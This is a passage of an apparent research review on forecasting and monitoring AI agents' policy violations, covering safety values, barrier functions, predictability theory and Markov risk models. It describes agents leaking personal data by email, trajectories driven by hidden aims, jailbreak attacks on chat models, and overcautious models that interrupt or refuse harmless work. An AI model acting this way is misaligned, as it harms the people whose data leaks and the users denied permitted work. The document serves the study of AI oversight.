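# Can an agent's distance from a policy violation be measured before it happens?

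## What "distance from a violation" can mean

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task in steps. At each step the model proposes an action, such as opening a file or sending a message, and software executes it and returns the result. Organisations that use agents set rules on what the agents may do, and they can run a monitor, a second program that checks the steps for breaches. Researchers have begun to ask whether a monitor can warn of a breach before it happens by estimating how close the agent is to one.

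Suppose a company does not allow customers' personal data to leave it, and asks an agent to send an outside consultant a summary of customer feedback. The agent reads the customer records, saves a summary that includes names and addresses copied from them, and emails the file to the consultant. Only the email breaks the rule, since the task required reading the records and saving a file is ordinary work. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) uses a similar run to introduce safety drift, a pattern in which actions that each look safe alone together amount to a violation. It is not obvious at which step of such a run the violation was near.

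A trajectory is the full sequence of actions and results in one run. A live monitor can use only the part seen so far, which is called a prefix. A policy violation is an action or sequence of actions that breaks a stated rule on what the agent may do. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) formally defines violations for rules that computer scientists call safety properties. Every trajectory that breaks such a rule contains a finite "bad prefix", after which no continuation can undo the violation. In the email run, the bad prefix is three steps long.

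Even when a rule is written down, researchers differ on what counts as breaking it. *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) counts only violating actions that the agent executed, so an email that a filter stopped would not count. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026), a test of agents on customer-management software, also counts prohibited attempts that the tool rejected. The two conventions can give different violation rates for the same agent.

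### Breaking a rule and failing a task

The agent in the email run got the summary to the consultant, so a benchmark that checked only for delivery would record a success. The reverse, in which an agent fails the task without breaking a prohibition, is also common. Sixteen systems made 2,640 attempts at the CRM-Agent-Bench tasks that carry explicit prohibitions. Of these attempts, 91.2% broke no prohibition, but only 66.8% also met every other requirement. Of the 876 failed attempts, 73.5% broke no prohibition.

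The share of successful runs that contain a violation depends heavily on the benchmark and on how a violation is defined. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) report in *Beyond Task Completion* that 27% to 78% of the successes recorded on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, involved a breach of procedure. Their broad definition includes misstating a policy to the customer or ignoring a stated preference, and they used a language model as the judge. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) reports lower rates. On AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks on tool-using agents, 71 of 570 successful training runs contained a violation. On a set of airline tasks, the figures were 1 of 152 in one batch and 10 of 189 in another, partly because the success check there compares the final database with the expected one, so a forbidden change often fails the task as well.

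A predictor of task failure may therefore say little about violations. It would have been right to give the email run a low score.

### Detecting, blocking and forecasting

Detection happens after the violation, as when an auditor reads the log once the email has gone out. Blocking happens slightly earlier, at what *PROVISO* (2026) calls the commitment point, when the model has proposed an action but the software has not yet run it. The monitor in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) blocks at this point. It allows every prefix until an action would break a rule, then stops that action. Forecasting means raising the alarm at an earlier prefix, before the agent has proposed anything forbidden.

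A monitor can block a violation without measuring distance, and for the email, blocking may be enough. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a similar case, in which an agent reads one file that partners may see and one confidential report, then tries to email an outside contact. The monitor allows both reads and records them. Before the email leaves, it checks the recipient against everything the agent has read and finds the confidential report, so it can block the email. The monitor needs that record because, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) argues, checking one call at a time cannot catch such a leak when the user is entitled to make each call.

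Forecasting a violation is useful when intervening just before it happens would be too late, or when there is no final action to block. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The agent starts dinner and then goes to fetch a package. After nine minutes it has done nothing forbidden, but it breaks the rule a minute later just by continuing its errand.

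### Four measures of distance

The simplest measure is the number of steps remaining until the violation. If the violation comes at step *v*, the distance after step *k* is *v* − *k*. This is two after the agent reads the records and one after it saves the summary. Nobody knows this number until the run is over, and a run with no violation has no such number. Researchers can use it to grade a monitor afterwards, but the monitor cannot calculate it from the steps taken so far.

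A monitor can instead estimate the probability that a violation occurs within the next *h* steps (the horizon), given the prefix and assuming that the agent continues as it is. Dhodapkar and Pishori compute such probabilities from recorded runs. They sort every prefix into one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical, violated) by the most sensitive data the agent has touched, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions are reversible. By their rules, reading customers' personal data puts the email run at "mild". Saving the summary leaves it there, and sending the email moves it straight to "violated".

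Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level reached a violation on the next step 13% of the time and within five steps 46.3% of the time. The five-step figure was 85.1% for communication tasks and under 5% for system administration and debugging. So the same kind of prefix can be near a violation or far from one, depending on the horizon and on which past runs the estimate comes from. The 85.1% figure may be too high, because the software that labelled the runs could not read the emails and would have counted an agent as a leaker even if it had removed every name.

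The failure margin measures how far the present state is from a forbidden one, without considering the agent's habits. For the stove rule, the natural margin is ten minutes minus the time already spent outside the kitchen. The email rule has no natural margin. We could count the five risk levels instead, but the run would then stay three levels short of a violation until the email, which crosses all three at once.

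It also matters whether a violation is still avoidable, meaning that some course of action could prevent it. In the email run, the violation is avoidable until the message is sent. The agent could delete the names, or the system could withdraw the agent's permission to send messages outside the company once it has read confidential data, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes. If the agent had scheduled the email for midnight and then lost access to the mail account, and nobody else could cancel it, the violation would have become unavoidable hours before it happened. Control theorists call the states from which a violation is avoidable the safe set, and they quantify the idea with a number called the safety value.

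There is some evidence that language-model agents get locked in like this, though it comes from task failure. *PIVOT* (Zhang, Popa and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that had broken a user's travel requirements, such as a price range. The researchers kept the first *k* steps of a failed run, let a fixed model continue, and looked for the largest *k* from which it could still meet the requirement. In the 20 cases they could label, this last recoverable point fell mid-run in 14, on the opening step in four and on the final step in two. This shows when one model stops recovering without help, which is weaker than showing that nothing could have saved the run. The method is also noisy, since a single attempt landed within one step of the majority answer in 63% of cases.

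Applied to the email run, the four measures look like this, with Dhodapkar and Pishori's figures for communication tasks supplying the probability.

| Measure | After reading the records | After saving the summary | After sending the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps remaining | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability of violation within five steps | 85.1% | 85.1% | 100% |
| Margin, in risk levels | 3 | 3 | 0 |
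| Still avoidable? | Yes | Yes | No |

After the agent has read the records, a violation is at once two steps away, three levels away, very likely and entirely avoidable. These descriptions are consistent, but they would lead an operator to do different things. Dhodapkar and Pishori call a state a "point of no return" when the probability of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. The term can mislead, because the probability is based on what earlier agents did, and an agent in that state can still turn back.

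Wang and colleagues measured one such disagreement in driving experiments. They ran a probability-based monitor and a margin-based one on the same simulated scenarios, using a driving system that contains no language model. Before one collision, the probability alarm came 12.57 to 38.66 seconds ahead, depending on its threshold, and the margin alarm came 0.58 to 1.71 seconds ahead. In another collision scenario, with both monitors at their least sensitive settings, the margin alarm came first by 0.04 seconds. The thresholds are on different scales, so we can't tell from these results which measure is better. The measures can disagree because a car closing fast on a distant obstacle is likely to hit it despite the wide margin, while a car crawling along in a queue is unlikely to hit anything even though its margin is thin.

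### What a useful measure must do

Under any of these notions, the monitor has to compute distance from the prefix alone, so the prefix must contain a precursor, something observable that makes a later violation more likely in this run. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) offers evidence that people can find precursors even among steps that look harmless individually. A language model wrote pairs of trajectories for the same task, one ethical and one driven by a hidden aim, and human readers saw only the part before the first openly unethical step. They scored 0.907 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missing unethical runs and flagging ethical ones. Flagging every run would have scored 0.667. The human score is somewhat inflated because the study excluded annotators who scored below 0.3, and precursors may be harder to detect in real agents' runs than in invented ones.

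The measure must also vary between runs of the same task. All 100 communication runs in Dhodapkar and Pishori's data ended in a labelled violation, so a monitor could have caught every one by recognising the type of task. That may be a reason to keep agents away from such tasks, but knowing the task type does not help an operator decide which of two runs of the same task to stop.

Distance can also be measured in time. *PASTABench* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) marks two turns in each of 1,139 synthetic runs, the first when a sign of risk appears and the second when continuing would cause irreversible harm. A good interruption falls in the window between them. In the email run, the window might open when names go into the summary, and it closes when the email is sent. The best of sixteen language models stopped the run inside the window and named the right hazard in 40.74% of cases. It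 stopped the run too late in only 0.70% of cases, but in 31.08% it did so before any sign of risk had appeared, which suggests overcaution more than foresight.

Predicting further ahead can give earlier warning but make the predictions less accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* that predictions of safety became substantially worse at longer horizons. In *PrefixGuard* (2026), which concerns task failure, a longer horizon consistently gave earlier warnings but did not consistently catch more failures.

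Finally, the measure has to stay low on harmless runs, which is hardest when they resemble violations. Another agent might read the same customer records but remove the names before sending the consultant a summary. Dhodapkar and Pishori's risk levels cannot distinguish that run from the leak. Every run in PASTABench leads to harm, so its figures do not show how often the same models would interrupt legitimate work.

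### Scoring a monitor

The 20 invented runs below illustrate the usual metrics. The monitor gives each prefix of a run a risk score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score reaches 0.60.

| Run | Violation at step | Highest score in the run | First alert at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.95 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.90 | 5 |
| 3 | 9 | 0.85 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 0.80 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | none |
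| 6 | none | 0.88 | 2 |
| 7 | none | 0.75 | 6 |
| 8 | none | 0.65 | 5 |
| 9 | none | 0.55 | none |
| 10 | none | 0.50 | none |
| 11 | none | 0.45 | none |
| 12 | none | 0.35 | none |
| 13 | none | 0.30 | none |
| 14 | none | 0.30 | none |
| 15 | none | 0.25 | none |
| 16 | none | 0.20 | none |
| 17 | none | 0.20 | none |
| 18 | none | 0.15 | none |
| 19 | none | 0.10 | none |
| 20 | none | 0.10 | none |

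Five of the 20 runs end in a violation, a base rate of 25%. The monitor alerts on four of the five, so its detection rate, also called recall, is 80%. It alerts on three of the 15 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Four of its seven alerts are correct, so its precision is 57%. Precision drops as violations become rarer, even if the detection rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same.

Lead time is the step of the violation minus the step of the first alert. It is four steps in run 1, one in run 2 and six in run 3. In run 4 it is minus one, because the alert came after the damage. The monitor therefore gave a usable warning in three of the five violating runs, although four runs count toward its detection rate. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because a monitor that alerted at the first step of every run would have the longest possible lead times and a false-alarm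 rate of 100%.

AUROC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen violating run has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and guessing gives 0.5. The table contains 5 × 15 = 75 such pairs. Runs 1 and 2 score higher than all 15 harmless runs, runs 3 and 4 score higher than 14 each, and run 5 scores higher than 9. The violating run therefore has the higher score in 67 of the 75 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.89.

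A monitor that ignores what happens in a run can still reach an AUROC like 0.89. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two programming tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the first task nine times and the second once. Suppose a predictor gives every run of the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every run of the second 0.9. Its AUROC over all 20 runs is 0.90, but within either task it is 0.5, because all ten runs have the same score.

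AUROC also doesn't depend on when an alert comes. If all four alerts on violating runs in the table had come one step after the violation, and each run's highest score had stayed the same, the AUROC would still be 0.89. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this on a failure in which a language model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A rule that fires only at the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, though it could never give early warning. The paper also tested probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, at successive layers of one model. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the failure as the probe at the worst layer.

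They address this by fixing the alert threshold in advance, at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept, and then comparing the time of the first alert with the start of the failure. They also test against random alarms with the same false-alarm rate, because even a random alarm will often precede a failure that starts late. Repetition starts at an identifiable token, but for an agent, someone first has to decide which step began the violation. In the email run, one could argue for either saving the summary or sending it.

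## What control theory and formal verification establish

Control theory defines exactly how far a system is from failure and whether a violation can still be avoided. Engineers developed these definitions for cars, aircraft and robots, where a correction at the moment of failure comes too late. Formal verification, which proves what a system can and cannot do, adds a test of whether an event can be predicted at all.

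### Failure margin and safety value

A car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres from an obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. A car with speed *v* and deceleration *a* needs *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop, so this one needs 400/10 = 40 metres. The failure margin is the distance to the obstacle, 30 metres. The safety value is that margin minus the stopping distance, 30 − 40 = −10 metres, and it is negative because the car can't stop in time even with full braking. At 15 metres per second, the failure margin would still be 30 metres, but the car would need only 22.5 metres to stop, so its safety value would be 7.5 metres and it could avoid the crash.

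The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the value reached zero half a second ago, when the car was 40 metres from the obstacle. If the driver brakes as hard as possible now, the car will still hit the obstacle two seconds later at 10 metres per second. An alarm set to a five-metre margin would sound long after the last chance to stop.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the general definition to language-model agents. Let ℓ(*s*) be the failure margin of a state *s*, positive outside the forbidden set and negative inside it. The safety value is

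V(*s*) = max over policies π of ( min over times *t* ≥ 0 of ℓ(*s*ₜ) ), starting from *s*₀ = *s*.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Each policy produces a run from a starting state *s*, and that run has a smallest margin. The safety value V(*s*) is the largest of these smallest margins across all policies. The safe set contains every state with V(*s*) ≥ 0, and no policy can prevent failure from a state outside it.

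Nobody has to try every policy to find this number. When the outcome of each action is certain, the value obeys a one-step rule:

V(*s*) = max over actions of min( ℓ(*s*′), V(*s*′) ), where *s*′ is the state that follows the action.

A program can therefore work backwards from the forbidden states. The expression inside the maximum also scores a single proposed action. A safety filter lets the action through if its score is positive and otherwise substitutes a fallback action, such as full braking. The filter restricts the agent as little as possible because it replaces an action only when the agent is about to leave the safe set.

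The value does not depend on the agent's habits. A car 60 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second has a value of 20 metres whether the driver is awake or asleep. A negative value therefore proves that a failure is coming, but a high value does not show that one is unlikely.

The value is also uninformative for many rules for office agents. The email run stays in the safe set until the agent sends the message, so a filter based on the value would act only at that point, like a monitor that blocks forbidden actions. The value is more useful when doing nothing is dangerous, as with a stove left on or an order that a shop will charge for at a fixed time.

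### Barrier functions

A filter that waits for the last possible moment needs an exact model of the car and the road. Control barrier functions start the correction earlier. An engineer chooses a function *h* that is zero or more in the states the system should stay in, and requires at every step that

*h*(next) ≥ (1 − γ) · *h*(now), with γ between 0 and 1.

The condition limits the fraction of the safety margin that one step may use (Ravula and Ramesh, 2026, *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning*). If *h* starts at or above zero and every step satisfies the condition, *h* never becomes negative. After *k* steps, it is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value.

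For the car, *h* can be the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. A car 60 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, with a stopping distance of 40 metres, has *h* = 20. If it held its speed for one second, *h* would fall to zero. With γ = 0.5 and one-second steps, the condition allows *h* to fall only to 10, so the filter brakes gently at first and harder as the obstacle gets closer.

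| Time | Distance | Speed | *h* now | Lowest *h* allowed next | Braking over the next second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60 m | 20 m/s | 20 m | 10 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 1 s | 41.25 m | 17.5 m/s | 10.6 m | 5.3 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 25.5 m | 14 m/s | 5.9 m | 2.95 m | 4 m/s² |
| 3 s | 13.5 m | 10 m/s | 3.5 m | 1.75 m | |

The value of γ determines how much legitimate movement the filter prevents. At γ = 0, the filter forbids any decrease in *h*, so a robot stalls near obstacles. At γ = 1, it forbids only steps that end outside the chosen states. Ravula and Ramesh tried a range of decay rates on a simulated robot arm, and the best were between 0.10 and 0.20.

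A function works as a barrier only if, in every permitted state, at least one available action satisfies the condition. Full braking keeps the car's distance minus its stopping distance constant, so the condition can always be met for that function. Distance alone does not meet this requirement. A car 30 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second would have to be at least 15 metres away a second later, but full braking leaves it at 12.5.

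When nobody can write down a suitable barrier function, a neural network can learn one from examples. Ravula and Ramesh did this for the robot arm and counted a plan as successful if the arm reached its target without touching anything. With one fixed obstacle, 75.6% of plans succeeded, 12 percentage points more than with the best of 35 versions of an ordinary collision classifier. The success rate was 83.8% with several possible obstacle positions but only 33.0% with fully random obstacles. Ravula and Ramesh attribute the drop to the training data, which came from a planner that ignored obstacles. Once the barrier corrected the planner, the arm reached states that were rare in that data. The same problem could affect a monitor trained on recorded agent runs if its interventions change what the agent does next.

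### Robustness scores and mixed units

Rules often cover a stretch of time instead of a single state. Engineers write such rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "the speed stays below 15 metres per second for the next ten seconds". Each rule has a robustness score, which is positive if the behaviour keeps the rule and negative if it breaks it. In this example, the score at each moment is 15 minus the speed, and the score for the whole ten seconds is the smallest of these, because the rule must hold throughout. If a condition only has to hold at some point in the period, the largest score is used instead. Two conditions joined by "and" get the smaller of their two scores, and two joined by "or" get the larger. The final score is a failure margin for the whole stretch of behaviour. REDriver, the margin-based monitor in Wang and colleagues' driving comparison,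 uses scores of this kind.

When the conditions have different units, the score from the "and" rule depends on which units the engineer chooses. Suppose a car must stay below 15 metres per second and at least two metres from any obstacle. It is travelling at 14 metres per second, five metres from a wall. The speed margin is 1 metre per second and the distance margin is 3 metres, so the combined score is 1. If the engineer had measured speed in kilometres per hour, the speed margin would be 3.6 and the combined score would be 3. An alarm set to go off below 2 would sound in the first case but not in the second.

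Changing the units never changes whether a score is positive or negative, so the score still detects violations correctly. Only the early warning becomes arbitrary, because it needs a threshold above zero. Engineers can divide each score by a typical value, but someone then has to decide how many metres count the same as one metre per second. For an agent that may spend at most $500 and send at most three emails to outsiders, there is no natural way to convert between dollars and emails. Dividing each remaining allowance by the rate at which the agent is using it would express both in minutes, but this requires a forecast of the rates.

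Many rules for agents involve no quantity. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) uses linear temporal logic, in which every basic statement is either true or false. After each step, the paper's monitor reports whether the agent has satisfied the rule, violated it, or done neither yet. It does this by rewriting the rule to state what remains to be done. For example, once the agent has picked something up, "pick something up and later put it down" becomes "put it down at some point."

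The rewritten rule shows an operator what is still outstanding, but not how near a violation is. For some rules, monitoring never produces a verdict. If every valid invoice must eventually be paid, no finite record can show a violation, because the payment could still come. Until the company adds a deadline, the agent cannot break the rule, so its distance from a violation cannot be measured.

### When prediction with certainty is possible

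Computer scientists model many machines as discrete-event systems, which move between states through separate events, some of them hidden from the observer. Genc and Lafortune (2009) studied when an observer can predict an event in such a system in *Predictability of event occurrences in partially-observed discrete-event systems*. Miao, Jančar and colleagues restate the definition in *Weak Prognosability of Discrete Event Systems*. A fault is predictable if, before every occurrence, there is a moment when every fault-free run consistent with the observations so far must lead to the fault within a fixed number of steps.

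*Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems* (Cassez and Grastien, 2013) gives the example of a machine that can produce either the harmless sequence *d*, *a*, *b*, *b*, *b*, … or the sequence *a*, *c*, *f*, in which *f* is the fault. The observer cannot see *d*, so after *a* it cannot tell which sequence the machine is following. If *c* comes next, the fault is certain, and the observer can predict it one event ahead. In a timed version of the example, a clock gives the observer more notice. If *b* does not occur during the first two time units, the observer knows the machine is following the faulty sequence and can predict the fault at least three time units before it occurs.

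A system is unpredictable exactly when one run can reach a point where the fault may come next while another run, with the same observations so far, can continue forever without it (*A Unified Framework for Verification of Observational Properties for Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*, 2022). Cassez and Grastien require a predictor to raise no alarm as long as a harmless continuation is possible, so their predictors never raise a false one.

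The definition is strict, since a single unpredictable fault makes the whole system unpredictable. Miao and colleagues therefore propose a weaker property, that an observer can predict at least one occurrence of the fault with certainty. In their example, a fault always follows the observation *a* on the next step, but may or may not follow the observation *b*. A known algorithm tests the strict property in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model, but computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm exists for the weaker one. Policy violations can also consist of several steps, and *Predictability of Sequence Patterns in Discrete Event Systems*, by Jéron, Marchand and colleagues, extends the strict test from single events to sequences of them.

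These algorithms do not apply directly to a language agent because nobody can draw a complete map of its states, but the condition for failure still applies. After saving the summary in the email run, the agent might send it or first remove the names, and the observations so far are the same in both cases. Language models usually sample each output from a probability distribution, so a harmless continuation almost always exists. A monitor that warns at this stage has to work with probabilities and accept some false alarms.

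The exception is an agent that can no longer change the outcome, as with the email scheduled for midnight. The prediction may still be useful, because the definition covers only what the system does by itself, and an outside administrator may be able to cancel the email.

### Tipping points

Ecologists and climate scientists look for statistical signs that a system is approaching a tipping point. As it gets closer, the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations grow and each measurement resembles the last one more closely. A simple model is *x*(next) = φ · *x*(now) + noise, where a φ near 1 means slow recovery. The variance of *x* is the noise variance divided by 1 − φ², so it is 1.3 times the noise variance at φ = 0.5, 5.3 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99.

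These signals require a system that stays near a resting state while conditions drift slowly, and a record long enough to measure the change. A single large shock can tip a system without producing any of them. The email run has only three steps and no resting state, so the signals can't be measured there. They might suit an agent that handles thousands of similar cases while its stored notes slowly change, but they would describe the stream of cases as a whole and could not identify which run was about to go wrong.

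### What the theory assumes

The guarantees of control theory assume that the controller has accurate information about the current state, an accurate model of how actions change that state, and a definition of which states are forbidden. All three assumptions are reasonable for a car braking on a dry road.

For a language agent, the relevant state may include the contents of a file, the identity of a recipient and the permissions on a folder. A monitor has to infer much of this from text. Alamdari and colleagues prove that every violation their monitor reports is real, provided that another program has correctly labelled the relevant facts at every step. They tested six language models as labellers in three simulated environments. The models labelled 98% to 99% of facts correctly in a science laboratory but only 77% to 79% in a truck-delivery task, and the largest models did hardly better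 than the smallest. Pandya and colleagues note that when the text fits several possible states of the world, a cautious filter has to keep the agent safe in all of them.

An agent's dynamics are even harder to model. In *Large Language Models in the Loop*, Du and Chan (2026) survey attempts to control physical and networked systems with language models. They write that language models "possess no native stability properties", meaning that nothing in their design ensures a return to the intended course after a disturbance. They also note that the same prompt can produce different outputs. They recommend that a conventional controller with proven properties run the machine, while the model only adjusts goals and limits from time to time. The model's mistakes then become disturbances to that controller, and engineers can analyse their effect if they can bound their size and frequency. Du and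 Chan offer this as a template for designers and name the lack of formal stability proofs as the field's central open problem. An agent that edits files and writes to customers usually has no such controller beneath it, and no equation describes how a customer will reply.

For some rules, such as a budget or a ten-minute limit, the easiest assumption to meet is that the forbidden set is defined exactly. A ban on revealing personal information does not define the set exactly, because whether a text breaks the rule depends on what the text means and who reads it. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that turning a vaguely worded rule into a formula can be difficult. Developers can instead train a classifier on examples of violations, but any guarantee then covers the set the classifier has learned, which may differ from the one the company intended.

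### Guardrails based on the safety value

Pandya and colleagues avoided most of these problems by working in simulators, where the program can compute every outcome. They trained ReGuard, a small language model with one billion parameters, to estimate the safety value from a text description and choose a recovery action. In the main test, the model steered a simulated vehicle past obstacles by choosing left, right or straight ahead at each step. The vehicle could not stop, so the model could not avoid a collision by refusing to act.

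ReGuard brought the vehicle safely to its goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A reference system that could read the vehicle's true position succeeded in 85.2%, so relying on the text description lowered the success rate relatively little. The best general-purpose model without special training, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5% of runs, though more recent models would probably score higher.

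As a monitor, ReGuard raised few false alarms, rejecting only 1% of the actions from which the best policy could still have recovered. But it overestimated its own driving ability, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery then failed. A safety value assumes the best possible response, so an operator with a weaker fallback will intervene too late.

A second experiment tested whether forecasting further ahead helps. Pandya and colleagues trained a comparison monitor to detect only whether the next action would cause a crash, and to stop the simulation if so. This gave the lowest failure rate, because a stopped run cannot crash, but the vehicle reached its goal no more often than without a monitor. They then paired the monitor with a recovery policy that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Success still did not rise substantially, because the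 alarm tended to come too late for the vehicle to turn away. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three driving models. Forecasting beyond the next step helped here because the vehicle could not stop and recovery took several steps.

A third test came closer to office work. An agent had to get a shopping cart below a $50 budget before checkout and could remove at most five items. The cart is in the safe set if removing its five most expensive items would bring the total under the limit. Removing a cheap item first can make failure unavoidable even with several removals left, and one of the untrained models failed a run this way. ReGuard succeeded in seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any training. Two smaller models succeeded in five. The experiment can show that the method works on this kind of task, but eight carts are too few to show how much it adds.

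In the last setting, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated human driver. When it advised only at moments its monitor flagged as risky, it gave advice at 62.1% of steps, and the driver's success rate rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. With a driver who listened only to urgent warnings, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The researchers supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so these results measure how well the model persuaded the driver and provide little evidence of how well it chose the action.

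Pandya and colleagues name two limits. Training requires a simulator that reliably shows whether a run ended safely, which many agent tasks lack, and each guardrail works for only one fixed rule.

### Looking a few steps ahead by sampling

Alamdari and colleagues forecast violations with the agent's own model instead of a simulator. At each step, the model generates several possible three-step continuations, and a formal monitor checks each one against the rule. If three of ten continuations break it, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.3. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system intervenes before the agent acts.

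The study compared three interventions. The first drew five outputs and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations. The second added the unfinished part of the rule to the prompt and told the model to check its compliance. The third handed the step to a copy of the model told only to follow the rules. Each method ran 40 times in each of three environments: the truck deliveries, a cooking game and the science laboratory. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention reduced the share of violations, and task performance did not drop significantly.

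The experiment measured rule-breaking directly, which few forecasting studies do, but it does not show how much the forecast contributed. The only baseline was an agent with no intervention. The researchers did not test the same reminders at random moments or at every step, so the reminders might have worked as well without a forecast. They also chose models capable enough to do the tasks but not so capable that violations became rare. The sampled continuations contain no replies from the environment, so an agent that has not yet opened a customer file cannot leak its contents in them, even if it is likely to do so after reading the file.

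Alamdari and colleagues have stronger evidence for the formal part of the monitor. In a separate test, language models read a long list of events and judged whether one event had occurred and another had followed it. The smaller models started making mistakes when the two events were about ten steps apart, and at longer distances they did little better than guessing. Larger models handled this pattern well but declined in the same way on a more complex one. The formal monitor makes no such mistakes if the labels are correct. When small language models labeled the events and the researchers used the formal monitor to check the timing, the combination found violations more reliably than the largest models did alone.

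### Barriers inside the model

Two other groups have moved the barrier into the language model itself. In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) present BarrierSteer, a method that works on hidden states, the lists of numbers a model computes while generating text. They collected hidden states from harmless and harmful replies and trained small networks to output positive values for the harmless states and negative values for the harmful ones. While the model writes, BarrierSteer checks the barrier condition at every token (a word or part of a word). If the condition fails, the method changes the hidden state just enough to satisfy it again.

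Tests of the method used prompts designed to trick four chat models into harmful replies, covering 80 harmful behaviours that had not appeared in training. Across nine kinds of attack, the success rate fell from 51.2% to 0.8% on Ministral-8B and from 19.5% to zero on Gemma-2-9B. Attacks optimised against the defended model succeeded more often, in 19.6% of cases on Ministral-8B and 53% on Gemma-2-9B. Without the defence, the corresponding rates were 74% and 70%.

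Steering mostly did little harm to ordinary use. Refusals of harmless prompts rose by less than five percentage points on every model. Scores on school mathematics problems fell by less than two points on two models and held steady on a third, but on the fourth, Qwen2-1.5B, they fell from 24.9% to 13.0%. Stronger steering did more damage, and at the highest setting Qwen2-1.5B refused 77% of harmless prompts.

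These experiments concern the content of single replies, and no agent carried out a task. The barrier is also a poor measure of distance. Training labeled every token of a harmful reply as unsafe, including tokens that came before anything harmful, so the score cannot measure how far away the harmful part is. Tran and colleagues state that the method's mathematical guarantee depends on the learned barriers capturing the intended property. The guarantee applies to hidden states and is not a strict worst-case guarantee for the text.

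An ordinary barrier keeps a system out of the forbidden set but lets it come arbitrarily close. In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation via Barrier Lyapunov Control*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) add a penalty that grows without bound as the system nears a chosen minimum distance from that set. They prove that, under certain conditions, the toxicity score of the generated text never comes closer to its limit than that distance. The proof applies to an idealised model that changes continuously, whereas real language models compute in separate layers.

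Singh and colleagues tested the filter on a model with two tokens and a single attention head, the component that passes information between tokens. The limit on the toxicity score was 0.5, and the required clearance was 0.1. In 150 trials, the median closest approach to the limit was 0.34 with the new filter, compared with 0.08 with an ordinary barrier. No trial crossed the limit, but 1.3% came closer to it than the required clearance. They suggest this happened because the simulation updates the filter in steps, while the proof assumes continuous updates.

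The extra clearance required corrections about 56 times as strong on average, and it gave limited protection against deliberate interference. When an adversary disturbed the corrections slightly, 18% of trials crossed the limit with the extra clearance, compared with 55% with the ordinary barrier. Doubling the disturbance raised these rates to 65% and 78%. Singh and colleagues make no claim about deployed language models.

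## Markov models of recorded action sequences

Nobody can write equations for how a language agent will behave, but an organisation that has run an agent hundreds of times has a record of the agent's actions. A Markov chain fitted to that record can forecast what the agent will do. The chain consists of a set of states and the probability of moving from each state to any other in one step. It assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the agent reached it. Unlike control theory's safety value, a Markov chain is based on how the agent tends to behave.

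### From recorded runs to a probability

Dhodapkar and Pishori base their risk levels on three factors, each graded on a fixed scale. Data exposure has five grades, from none to credentials. Tool power has four (reading, writing files, running code and using the network), and reversibility has three (full, partial and none). Together they give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possible states. Data exposure and tool power can only rise, so an agent that has read a password stays at the credentials grade for the rest of the run.

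Twelve rules assign each state to one of the five risk levels. A program tries the rules in order and applies the first that fits. In the email run, the second rule produces the violation, because it covers any agent that has touched sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

Next, the program counts how often each level followed a given level in the recorded runs, then divides each count by the total for that given level. Dhodapkar and Pishori obtained these probabilities from 285 runs containing 2,375 transitions.

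| From | To safe | To mild | To elevated | To critical | To violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.14 | – | – |
| Mild | – | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Elevated | – | – | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Critical | – | – | – | 0.93 | 0.07 |
| Violated | – | – | – | – | 1.00 |

The last column gives the probability of a violation on the next step. To look further ahead, let M(*h*), E(*h*) and C(*h*) be the probabilities of a violation within *h* steps from the mild, elevated and critical levels. The violation either comes on the next step or comes within *h* − 1 steps of wherever the next step leads. Therefore

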